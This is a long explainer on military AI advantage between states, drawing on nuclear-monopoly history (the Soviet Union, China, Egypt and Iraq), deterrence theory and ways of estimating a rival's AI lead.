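# How states respond to a rival's decisive military AI advantage

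## What is a decisive military AI advantage?

A decisive military AI advantage is a lead in military artificial intelligence, or in cyber operations that depend on it, large enough for one state to defeat or coerce a particular rival with losses it would accept. The leading state is the one ahead in the relevant capability, and the trailing state is its rival, however strong in other respects. Armed forces already use AI to sort intelligence, guide drones and search computer networks for weaknesses, and some analysts expect far stronger systems to overturn the balance of power between states. Others think that nuclear weapons and the practical difficulty of turning software into military power will prevent this.

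Much of this debate borrows its ideas from the nuclear age. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) attributes this to the precedent of nuclear weapons, a single technology that made states rethink their strategy and exposed everyone to disaster. The comparison has limits, since AI is not a weapon, but most of the debate's vocabulary comes from it.

### Military and strategic advantage

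A decisive military AI advantage is much narrower than the "decisive strategic advantage" that writers on AI often discuss. It concerns one rival, it can be temporary, and a state can have it without controlling the rival's economy or politics. A decisive strategic advantage is the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely, a definition that *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) credits to forthcoming work by Coates. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements by people who believe in such an advantage and who say that, past a certain point, the lead either becomes permanent or keeps growing.

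The Gulf War of 1991 is an example of the weaker condition. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, discusses it in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops, tanks and guns as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. But the coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights, a technological lead that Aschenbrenner puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The war killed 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Saddam Hussein still stayed in power until 2003, so even this lead fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

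The United States has no such lead over China. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, note that the United States might ultimately win an all-out war but would not risk losing, say, one major American city to do so. China's conventional forces are also far stronger than Iraq's were, but a handful of nuclear warheads that are sure to arrive would alone make the losses unacceptable.

Deterrence protects China in this example. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) summarises the classic account by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a state combines credible threats with assurances to keep an adversary from doing something it has not yet done. The assurances are essential because an adversary that expects punishment either way gains nothing by holding back. Compellence uses threats or force to make a rival change what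 it is already doing. For example, a leading state practises deterrence if it threatens to black out a rival's cities should the rival invade a neighbour, and compellence if it makes the same threat to get the invading troops to withdraw.

Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a counterforce strike. A counterforce strike is an attack on a state's nuclear forces and their command system to prevent that retaliation. States protect their second strike by putting missiles on submarines and on trucks that keep moving. A preventive attack aims to stop a future shift in power, for example by bombing a rival's data centre years before the rival could field a dangerous system. A pre-emptive attack responds to an imminent threat, such as missiles that the rival is about to launch.

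### Three kinds of lead

A lead in one field is the most limited kind of advantage. A state with much better cyber tools could steal secrets, cut off electricity or disrupt a rival's supplies, but the rival would still have its tanks, ships and missiles. Even Aschenbrenner, who expects AI to be decisive, accepts that a country can fall behind in one or two technologies, such as stealth or hypersonic missiles, and make up for it in other areas.

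A lead across conventional war is worth more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it "subnuclear dominance", in which the leading state can project power widely and subdue its adversaries but leaves nuclear deterrence intact. The paper's examples include new generations of drones, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and a cyberweapon able to destroy a country's critical infrastructure all at once. A lead in cyber operations becomes a lead across conventional war once attacks can keep enough of an opponent's forces and supplies out of action for long enough.

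Hendrycks and his co-authors use the term "strategic monopoly" only for a lead that could defeat nuclear retaliation. A state might gain such a lead by detecting its rival's submarines, locating its mobile launchers, or building a missile defence that stops whatever survives a first strike. Experts disagree on whether AI could make this possible. A trailing state without nuclear weapons may already be defenceless against a rival that dominates conventional war, whereas a nuclear-armed state keeps its last protection until the rival can defeat retaliation.

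### From a strong model to military power

None of these leads follows from merely having the best AI model. Lonergan, borrowing a term from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, calls AI a general-purpose technology. She likens it to electricity, which enables other capabilities but is not itself a military capability. The current and near-term uses she lists include analysing intelligence, advising commanders or deciding in their place, steering weapons such as drones, and attacking and defending computer networks. Each may affect deterrence differently. Unlike a nuclear warhead with a missile to carry it, a language model is software rather than a weapon, and a state would need a good deal more than the model to achieve victory.

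A program that recognises tanks from the air first needs realistic pictures of tanks, including muddy, camouflaged and half-hidden ones. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* in November 2026. According to the Syrian news agency SANA's *The Chinese Army and American Nvidia Chips* (2026, in Arabic), the report finds that Chinese researchers regard the shortage of realistic and varied data as an obstacle for unmanned systems, and that experience with Russian drones in Ukraine could help Chinese designers.

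Military integration of AI can lag far behind the models themselves. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that in mid-July 2026 the US Air Force told many of the country's largest military contractors to remove all products of the AI company Anthropic from their weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month, the contractors learned that they could disregard the order for now. The order arose from a quarrel over the limits that Anthropic wanted to place on military use of its technology. Lonergan raises the general problem that private firms do most of the innovation, and their interests may differ from those of the government that relies on them.

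A military AI advantage also depends on weapons and the factories that make them. A program that finds a target is of little use without a missile in range, and a long war uses up missiles. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds that AI has to perform specific valuable tasks at a price that compares well with other options, and that converting AI into power may sometimes not work at all. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* likewise holds that even very advanced AI could bring strategic surprise only if armed forces had integrated its applications into their capabilities.

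Soldiers must also learn when to trust the system. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a cycle in which users at first trust a new technology more than its performance warrants and stop looking for its errors. Later, it may perform better than they believe, and they leave a good tool unused. Practice helps users match their trust to the system's performance. China's military exercises in 2026, according to SANA, included joint action by crewed and uncrewed systems and the use of AI to recognise targets and distribute fire. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that two committees of the US House of Representatives found that China's military uses DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese commercial models, in cyber training. This evidence is limited, because the committees' chairmen want tighter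 restrictions on Chinese models and drills do not prove skill in war. Still, a state that trains hard with a second-best model may get more out of it than a state that has the best one but cannot get it into service.

### The claim that advanced AI would be decisive

People who expect a decisive advantage are mostly thinking of future systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs important cognitive tasks at or above human level across a wide range of fields, with some autonomy. Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Neither definition includes military capability, so people who expect a decisive advantage must also explain how these cognitive abilities would produce one.

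Aschenbrenner argues that a lead in AI would become a military advantage through faster research. Superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and they might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Robots would also automate physical labour, so the leading state could outproduce its rivals, building billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors. A lead of one to three years might then be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, and if the systems improved fast enough, a few months could be sufficient. He thinks the advantage would extend to nuclear forces, because better sensors would locate submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the weapons, and missile defences would stop the rest. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of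 science or how much the many frictions would slow progress.

Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that superintelligence matters mainly because it would speed up all later military invention. The only state to have it might be as overwhelming to its rivals as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, to show that a race to build it would be dangerous even on the racers' own premises. For the claim to hold, they argue, the jump in military capability must be extremely rapid or discontinuous. If gains were gradual, other states could keep rough parity by running their own projects, or could see the danger coming and interfere. The new capability must also undermine existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones. They add that the advantage from AGI might go to the state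 that spreads it through its economy rather than the one that leads in building it.

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the claim rests on argument alone, and both conditions are open to doubt. Expecting a century of progress in a decade assumes that research is what limits weapons development, but weapons also need testing, factories and trained crews. The evidence for the nuclear condition is even weaker. Iraq, one of Aschenbrenner's examples, had no nuclear weapons. He also cites the interception of 99 per cent of some 300 Iranian missiles fired at Israel, but the same rate against nuclear warheads would let three through. Patell and Guest point out that a decisive strategic advantage would require a state to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptable level, which depends on several demanding technical conditions. Coates, whose definition they use, thinks this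 unlikely. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani describe nuclear deterrence as a key check on what even technologically powerful states can impose on weaker ones. By contrast, AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* predicts that AI will make military hardware so much cheaper by the mid-2030s that counterforce strikes become a realistic possibility.

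### Where things stand in November 2026

The United States and China lead in military AI, and American companies are ahead in the strongest models and in chips. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, a US commission found that the gap in available computing power remains significant, mainly because of American export controls.

The clearest public marker of a new capability is in cyber operations. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Under OpenAI's rules, a model qualifies if it can, without human help, find flaws that the makers of many well-defended real systems don't know about and turn them into working attacks. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only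 a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra escaped the protections of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days after the announcement, as its *Safety overview* (2026) records, and planned to limit the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first.

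This is strong evidence of technical skill, but it comes from the developer's own assessment, which tested the model on a browser rather than a military command network. It also doesn't show how much of that skill the American government can use. Rivals may respond before they know. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers treated the Go-playing program of Google DeepMind, a private firm, as an extension of American state power. There are some grounds for that connection, since current and former US officials described tests of whether Mythos, an Anthropic model, could break into highly protected foreign networks.

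Fear of a decisive American AI advantage already exists in China, though no state has yet shown such an advantage over a major power. The New York Times published a review of more than 100 Chinese studies on 23 November 2026, according to *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) and La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). Some of the military researchers doubt that China's roughly 620 warheads would survive an American strike guided by AI. Two, at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing, write that AI could shorten American nuclear decisions from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. La Nouvelle Tribune cautions that the review does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, least of all mobile or hidden ones. The fear may still make Beijing less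 willing to limit its arsenal, and Patell and Guest argue that a perceived threat can raise the risk of preventive attack even if the advantage proves technically impossible.

### Responses open to a trailing state

A trailing state that faces such a lead, or expects one, can combine several responses:

- rely on whatever restrains the leading state, from the threat of nuclear retaliation to the cost of a long war;
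- blunt the leader's systems by hiding, dispersing and deceiving, and by hardening its own networks;
- sabotage or attack the leader's AI programme before the lead becomes decisive, or threaten to, which is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose;
- narrow the gap through its own development, through theft, or with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download;
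- seek protection or technology from an ally;
- press for norms, treaties and believable promises that limit what the leader does with its lead;
- give way on some demands in order to keep what matters more.

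## How did states without nuclear weapons act against rivals that had them?

States without nuclear weapons have often fought or defied rivals that had them. Such a confrontation, in which only one side has nuclear weapons, is called a nuclear monopoly, and it is the closest historical case of a state facing a weapon it cannot match. *Tempting Fate* (Avey 2019) cites a widely used list of conflicts that contains sixteen wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, and nineteen between states that both lacked nuclear weapons. For example, China attacked American troops in Korea in 1950, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973. None of these wars ended in a nuclear strike.

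The totals do not show that nuclear weapons fail to deter. Most nuclear states are great powers that get into many disputes, and a count of wars leaves out every challenge that a state considered and dropped. Kelly Greenhill, who reviews the book in Rubin, Gibbons and colleagues' *Roundtable 13-5* (2021), adds that the nuclear-armed side started about two-thirds of the sixteen wars. But in most cases the non-nuclear state could have avoided a fight by giving way, and would have kept its government and territory. Paul Avey, a political scientist at Virginia Tech, wants to explain why these states did not give way.

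### Avey's argument

Avey starts with what a state gains from using a nuclear weapon. The state can punish the enemy by destroying a city so that the government gives in, or it can destroy the forces the enemy needs to carry out its plan. The gain depends on what other weapons could do. If conventional bombs would destroy an airfield just as well, the nuclear weapon adds nothing, and even a small drawback is enough to rule it out.

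The extra drawbacks of a nuclear strike are usually large. It may ruin the territory the user is fighting for, harm friends and neutral neighbours, bring new states into the war, turn foreign governments against the user and encourage other states to build nuclear weapons. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, another of the reviewers, points out that the user is worse off in the long run whether or not the strike works. If it succeeds, other states learn that they need the bomb, and if it fails, the user's remaining arsenal becomes less frightening.

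Avey then argues that a nuclear state has more to gain from using its nuclear weapons as its situation gets worse. A government about to lose its army or its capital may accept consequences that it would never accept over a border dispute. The non-nuclear state therefore has room to act as long as it does not threaten its rival's survival or vital interests. It guesses where the rival's threshold for nuclear use lies, sets its own limit lower, and gambles that the guess is right. It can also try to raise that threshold. A powerful ally or a stock of chemical weapons makes a nuclear strike more dangerous for the rival, while modest aims and well-protected targets reduce what the rival would gain from one. Avey treats the norm against nuclear use as another deterrent, because a non-nuclear state can hope that foreign outrage will hold its rival back.

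Avey's least intuitive claim is that a challenger with weak conventional forces has more freedom to act than one with strong forces. A strong army might defeat the nuclear state in a conventional war, which would give that state a good reason to use its nuclear weapons. A weak army can't do this, so its government can go further before a nuclear strike becomes worthwhile for its rival. Alexander Lanoszka, who reviews the book in Mehta's *Book Review Roundtable*, calls this a "Goldilocks rule", under which the challenger must be strong enough to fight but too weak to make its rival desperate. Avey therefore predicts that wars under nuclear monopoly will mostly pit a nuclear state against a much weaker opponent, and that the nuclear state will not face serious danger to its territory, its critical military assets or its government.

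### The Soviet Union, 1945–49

Stalin took the American bomb seriously from the start. Avey's chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States* quotes him telling Soviet scientists after Hiroshima that the balance had been broken and that a bomb of their own would remove a great danger. He ordered a crash programme even though the Soviet economy was struggling. In public he belittled the weapon, saying in September 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. Avey thinks this was a pose by Soviet leaders, who expected the United States to blackmail them and wanted to show that it wouldn't work. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), drawing on the historian David Holloway, likewise explains the hard Soviet line on Berlin and Eastern Europe as an attempt to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly.

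Stalin also had reasons to think that the United States would not launch a surprise attack. It had nine bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and 50 or 56 in 1948, depending on the count, and the spy Klaus Fuchs had given Moscow a good idea of how few there were. Until mid-1948, only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble a single bomb. In a simulated attack ordered by the new head of Strategic Air Command, not one aircrew hit its target.

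The Soviet Union had a large advantage on the ground, with about 175 divisions, while the main American combat force in Germany was about two. American officials thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in about six months, and their war plans relied on atomic bombing to make up for their weakness on the ground. In Avey's theory, the Soviet Union was therefore the kind of challenger that has to be most careful.

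The Soviet Union was careful before 1948. Stalin dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran, let his demands for control of the Turkish Straits lapse and gave the Greek Communists little help. Germany mattered more to him. In June 1948 the United States, Britain and France agreed to set up a West German state and announced a new currency for their zones. Soviet leaders saw the planned state as part of a hostile Western bloc. The Soviet Union then cut the road, rail and river links between the Western zones and Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone.

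The Soviet Union limited its actions even during the Berlin blockade. It had tested American reactions for months with smaller disruptions. It did not prepare its troops in Germany for an attack or jam the radars, which would have badly hampered the airlift that supplied the city. Soviet officials kept working with their Western counterparts at the Berlin Air Safety Center, which managed the flights, and food and coal continued to reach West Berlin through legal trade with the Soviet zone. The airlift succeeded, and in May 1949 Stalin ended the blockade rather than escalate. He had not stopped the creation of West Germany, and his government had to confirm the access rights it had challenged.

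The bomb's role in this restraint is harder to show. Avey admits that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed an American nuclear response when deciding what to do about Berlin, and a country that had just survived the German invasion had other reasons to avoid a war. The best evidence is that the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership body, approved new air defences, especially around Moscow, on 30 June 1948. This was six days after the full blockade began and before the United States sent sixty B-29 bombers to Britain as a signal. Those bombers could not carry nuclear weapons, and the Soviets probably knew it. Avey agrees with Holloway that the monopoly probably made Soviet leaders more cautious about using force, but also less willing to compromise, because they feared looking weak.

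### China, Egypt and Iraq

China entered the Korean War five years after Hiroshima, and its leaders feared a nuclear strike. According to Reid Pauly, another contributor to Mehta's collection of reviews, they responded by keeping the violence inside Korea. They also relied on the Soviet Union, which by then had the bomb. As Gibbons summarises the case, they expected that the United States would not risk a wider war with the Soviets once Soviet air power was behind China. This was a gamble, since Greenhill notes that the Eisenhower administration had a plan to use nuclear weapons if the negotiations to end the war failed in 1953.

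China confronted the United States again in 1954 and 1958, over small islands that Taiwan's government held near the Chinese coast. According to Ariel Petrovics, another reviewer, Chinese leaders took the same approach throughout these years, limiting the immediate danger they posed to the Americans while increasing the military and diplomatic harm that a nuclear strike would do to the United States. They did not regard this as a lasting solution. Mao Zedong said in 1956 that China needed the bomb if it did not want to be bullied, and China tested one in 1964.

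Egypt fought Israel in 1969–70 and, on a larger scale, in October 1973 to recover the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had taken in the Six Day War of 1967. Egyptian leaders believed that Israel would use nuclear weapons only if Egyptian troops crossed Israel's pre-1967 borders. They never planned to advance deep into Sinai, and they used back channels to make their limited aims known. They also sought chemical weapons as a deterrent and looked to the Soviet Union for protection.

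Gibbons finds the evidence on Egyptian beliefs convincing, but Lanoszka asks whether the Israelis understood those beliefs. Moshe Dayan, Israel's defence minister, reportedly spoke in 1973 of "the end of the third temple", meaning Israel's possible destruction. If he meant it, the limits on Egypt's attack were clear mainly to the Egyptians, and Egypt's safety depended partly on how quickly the Israeli army recovered.

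Saddam Hussein expected his enemies to use nuclear weapons if a war went badly enough for them. Captured Iraqi records quote him as saying that the Americans or the British would do so "if the going gets hard", and that Israel would too. He still invaded Kuwait in 1990. He counted on the damage a nuclear strike would do to America's reputation and on his chemical weapons, which he kept in reserve because he thought using them might bring a nuclear response. His government also invested in civil defence.

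Gibbons is less sure about the Iraqi case, because some of Saddam's remarks sound like boasting by a man who wanted to lead the Arab world. Avey replies that Iraqi officials discussed nuclear use among themselves several times and that these discussions affected specific policies. Whatever Saddam believed, the American-led coalition drove him out of Kuwait with conventional weapons. In 2003 he again resisted American demands and lost power.

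### Which strategies failed

All four governments avoided a nuclear strike, but only China and Egypt gained much, while the Soviet Union and Iraq failed. Pauly thinks China arguably profited most. Egypt did badly in the later fighting but eventually got Sinai back in a US-mediated settlement.

Limited aims served Egypt best. President Anwar Sadat did not have to defeat Israel, since a foothold in Sinai could be enough to restart diplomacy. Limited aims also gave Israel less reason to use nuclear weapons than a march on Tel Aviv would have. The Soviet Union had a limited aim in Berlin too, but it needed the United States to give up something important, and the Americans found a way around the pressure.

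A state that holds back its strongest tools to avoid provoking a nuclear-armed rival may be left without enough to win. The Soviet Union mostly did not interfere with the Berlin airlift of 1948–49, and the airlift defeated its blockade. Iraq did not use its chemical weapons in the 1991 Gulf War, even though it was losing.

China and Egypt, the two states that gained something, had a nuclear-armed patron, while the Soviet Union and Iraq did not. Four cases are too few to prove that the patron made the difference, and Gibbons argues that the Chinese and Egyptian cases resemble a confrontation between nuclear powers more than a true monopoly. Greenhill adds that an ally can make things worse for the non-nuclear state, because its rival may feel more threatened by an opponent with powerful friends.

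States that counted on their rivals' reluctance to use nuclear weapons were right, in that nobody used one. That reluctance did not protect Saddam in 1991, because the coalition did not need nuclear weapons to win. A rival's reluctance to use one weapon protects a state only if the rival's other weapons can't do the same job.

### Do nuclear threats work?

Avey studies how non-nuclear states behave, while other political scientists disagree about whether nuclear states get what they want from threats. In their 2017 book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examine more than 200 compellent threats of military force made between 1918 and 2001 and find that nuclear-armed states were no more successful with such threats than other states. Nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing land, and carrying out a nuclear threat would seriously damage the interests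 of the state that made it. Avey notes that Sechser and Fuhrmann still consider nuclear weapons irreplaceable for self-defence.

Matthew Kroenig takes the opposite view. He finds that states with more nuclear weapons than their opponents tend to win crises, and are more likely to make compellent threats and to succeed with them. He accepts that compellence is harder than deterrence but denies that this makes nuclear weapons irrelevant to it. His best-known statistical study (2013) covers 52 pairs of opponents that both had nuclear weapons, so it offers little direct evidence about crises in which only one side had them. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal do study such crises, and they find that nuclear states tend to prevail over non-nuclear opponents, and to do so quickly.

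Part of this disagreement comes from what each study counts. Beardsley and Asal count a nuclear state as prevailing even if its opponent only drops a demand, which is closer to successful deterrence than to compellence. A dataset of threats misses any concession that a frightened state makes before anyone threatens it. The findings are compatible if nuclear weapons are good at stopping a weaker state from going further but much worse at making it give up what it already has. The Berlin crisis fits this reading because the Soviet Union did not escalate, but no American threat forced it to lift the blockade at the start.

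### Objections to Avey's cases

Three of Avey's four cases involve the United States, and the fourth involves Israel, a close American partner. Petrovics suggests that the United States may be unusually restrained, or unusually bad at deterring challengers. Gibbons similarly argues that the United States built much of the system that discourages the spread of nuclear weapons and would lose more than most states by breaking the norm against using them. A state that challenges a different nuclear power might therefore be less safe.

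Jeffrey Kaplow questions Avey's evidence that non-nuclear states with strong conventional forces are more cautious about fighting nuclear rivals. Almost every state strong enough to endanger the United States or the Soviet Union has nuclear weapons, so such wars may be rare because few strong non-nuclear states exist, rather than because those states are cautious. Israel allows a better test because it has fought neighbours of roughly its own strength, but the numbers for Israel do not support Avey's pattern. Avey replies that the numbers do not account for the higher quality of Israel's forces. This is plausible, but it means that the one good statistical test of the claim depends on a judgement about quality.

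Another objection is that the theory requires leaders to know more than they can. Greenhill doubts that a government can reliably guess its rival's threshold for using nuclear weapons, which may change with the person in charge. Abigail Post, the fourth reviewer in the roundtable, notes that the book does not test whether the guesses were right. Avey replies that the leaders he studied searched uncertainly for a solution, sometimes reversed themselves, and took a gamble that has not yet ended in disaster. He also concedes that some may have decided to fight before they found reasons to discount the bomb.

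Greenhill suspects that many of these states fought because they saw no acceptable alternative, rather than because they thought they were safe. Avey largely agrees. In his cases, Soviet leaders feared a revived Germany in a Western bloc, and Egyptian leaders could not accept the loss of Sinai. But Avey did not compare these governments with others that had similar grievances and did not challenge a nuclear rival, so his cases cannot show how often nuclear weapons deter a challenge.

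Avey ran a rough check for the roundtable on whether a strengthening norm against nuclear use had made non-nuclear states bolder. If it had, their conflicts with nuclear-armed rivals should have become more common, but he found a modest decline after adjusting for the number of nuclear-armed states. There is fairly good evidence that leaders took the bomb into account, but much weaker evidence that their precautions prevented its use, since the nuclear state may never have intended to use it.

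### Ukraine and Iran

Avey applied his argument to current wars in "When Nuclear Weapons Fail to Deter" (*Foreign Affairs*, 6 March 2025). According to a summary in Knowt's *1010 notes*, a set of student notes, his main examples are Ukraine's strikes on Russia and Iran's missile attacks on Israel. Russia's and Israel's nuclear arsenals did not prevent these limited conventional attacks, although the fear of mutual destruction prevented a large war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

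On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with drones it had placed deep inside Russia (Malkasian and Constantino 2025, *Nuclear Powers, Conventional Wars*). Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* treats these bombers as part of Russia's nuclear forces. Avey expects a non-nuclear state to leave such assets alone, so this attack fits the theory less well. Yet in November 2025 Chyba wrote in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* that nuclear weapons were still unused. Perhaps Russia's threshold for using them was higher than a cautious challenger would have assumed, or perhaps losing some bombers did not matter enough, since Russia also has nuclear missiles on land and at sea.

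Russia's nuclear arsenal was more useful against Ukraine's supporters than against Ukraine itself. *Nuclear Opportunism and Strategic Ceiling* argues that Russia used the arsenal to shield its conventional operations, confident that Western powers would not intervene directly. A patron can therefore send weapons and money but still refuse to fight.

Iran tried another approach, staying close to being able to build a nuclear weapon without building one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) points out that a threat to build one should have been credible in 2023–25, when Iran was in conflict with two stronger, nuclear-armed adversaries and its vital interests were at risk. Israel nonetheless attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and Israel and the United States have carried out further strikes on the country since February 2026. The Soviet Union got its bomb in 1949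 without being attacked, but Iran's experience suggests that a state can be most exposed when it has nearly caught up.

### How far the analogy holds for AI

Post suggests that Avey's theory could apply to other weapons. The theory requires only a leading state that weighs the costs and benefits of using its advantage, and a trailing state that tries to influence that calculation. A trailing state that fears a rival's AI might well respond as the Soviet Union did to the American nuclear monopoly, by belittling the technology in public, spying on it, building defences and starting a crash programme. It might also become harder to negotiate with.

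The analogy is weakest on the consequences for the state that uses its advantage. Avey's non-nuclear states had room to act because a nuclear strike would badly damage the interests of the state that launched it. Most military uses of AI do no such damage. A leading state can use AI every day to steal documents, sort intelligence or look for weak points in a network without starting a war or destroying anything it wants. The Soviet Union could lower the risk of an atomic attack by leaving the airlift alone, but a weaker state could not persuade a rival to stop reading its messages by showing similar restraint.

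Weakness also stops being an advantage when the rival has a decisive AI lead. In Avey's theory, a weak state is less likely to face nuclear attack because its rival can win without nuclear weapons. An AI lead is one of the things that would let the rival do so. Iraq in 1991 is therefore a better guide than Berlin in 1948 to facing such a rival, because the coalition could use its technological lead freely.

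Some extreme uses of AI may still work more like a nuclear strike. A cyberattack that shut down a whole country's electricity could kill many civilians, spread to neutral states and provoke a wider war. The leading state might keep such an attack for an emergency, and a trailing state could then make it less likely by limiting its own aims. Limiting its aims would not protect the trailing state from smaller attacks that might wear it down.

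A nuclear weapon was also easier to recognise than a decisive AI advantage would be. Everyone had seen what it did to Hiroshima, and Stalin had a rough count of the bombs. In the essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI progress could be good enough to justify starting a war, and sees no obvious point at which to attack.

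AI also offers no obvious way to end a monopoly. The American arsenal grew from two bombs in 1945 to 170 in 1949, but the Soviet Union did not have to match it. The first Soviet test ended the monopoly, and over time a smaller arsenal could still threaten unbearable damage. A state that copies last year's best AI model gets no comparable protection, because the leader's systems keep improving.

But the historical cases may make the trailing state's position look worse than it is. None of Avey's four challengers had nuclear weapons at the time. China and Russia do, so the analogy fits them only if AI can defeat nuclear retaliation. It fits a trailing state without nuclear weapons much better.

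The last difference is how much time states have to adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) lists what states built in response to nuclear weapons, including arms control agreements, a doctrine of deterrence, missile defences and bunkers, and predicts that powerful AI will require changes on a similar scale. RAND, an American research organisation, argues in *Time Allowed for Adaptation in Nuclear Strategy—That Won't Hold for AGI* that such gradual adjustment will not be possible again. The United States and its rivals may have to build security arrangements in advance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare by making its AI industry more resilient and developing counters to an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever course AI progress takes.

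This argument depends on how quickly better AI becomes military power. The Soviet Union had four years to catch up, and for most of that time the United States had too few bombs and bombers to win a war with nuclear weapons alone. If new AI systems have to wait for data, factories and trained crews, a trailing state may have a similar amount of time. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of a few months could be decisive, it would have only months.

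## How can a state judge the size of a rival's AI lead?

A trailing state can't choose a sensible response until it has some idea of how far behind it is. In the nuclear age, states sometimes had very clear evidence. In July 1949, the CIA still thought that mid-1953 was the most likely time for a first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and kept quiet about it. Five days later, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its air filters. Scientists worked out that the dust came from an atomic explosion, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

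A company can finish training an AI model far better than its last one without any outward change to the building that houses it. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, warns that AI might make important discoveries inside a small data centre, where a rival would find them almost impossible to see. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports a consensus that detection has a clear advantage over concealment for nuclear programmes.

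A state may not gain a decisive AI lead at a single, detectable moment. Lonergan questions the assumption that a state either has a decisive AI capability or lacks it, so that everyone would know when it had crossed the threshold. AI systems improve gradually and unevenly, whereas a bomb either explodes or doesn't. Pruet and colleagues use the term "spiky AI" for systems with extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas, such as hacking. A state with such a system could be far ahead of its rival in one kind of operation and level with it in the rest.

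### Capability, integration and effect

A trailing state has to estimate what the leader's best model can do, whether the leader's armed forces have integrated it, and whether it would work against the trailing state in particular. Evidence about one of these is only weak evidence about the others.

The capability of a rival's models is the easiest part of its AI lead to study, because companies publish test results and sell access to many of their models. Military integration is harder to judge and can lag far behind the models. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks integration matters more than the technology.

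The effect of an AI lead depends on the opponent's equipment and habits. A model that breaks into common office software may fail against a military network that runs other programs and has no outside connection. Even the leader may not know whether its model would succeed, because it can't rehearse on its rival's real network without risking discovery. The trailing state knows its own defences better, though not perfectly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that cyberattacks could secretly compromise a state's systems before a confrontation.

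A decisive lead requires all three conditions, so it is less likely than any one of them. For example, a trailing state might estimate an 80% chance that the leader's model is good enough, a 50% chance that the leader's forces can use it if it is, and a 50% chance that it works against this opponent if they can. The chance of a decisive lead is then 20%, a quarter of what an analyst would estimate from the model alone.

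### What a rival can and can't observe

Large AI projects need a lot of equipment, and much of it is visible. Satellites can photograph data centres and their cooling systems. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that American intelligence could follow Chinese progress through the electricity that data centres draw from the grid, the flow of smuggled chips, and lists of important organisations and researchers. A trailing state could watch a leader in the same way.

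| Visible sign | What it indicates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power use | How much computing the state could do | Which models run there, and for whom |
| Chip purchases and smuggling | How fast computing power could grow | How well the software uses the chips |
| Budgets, contracts and exercises | Which military uses the state is pursuing | Whether the systems would work in war |
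| Released models | Skills that outsiders can test | Stronger models that the developer has kept back |
| Research papers and staff | Where the state's expertise lies | Results that it keeps secret |

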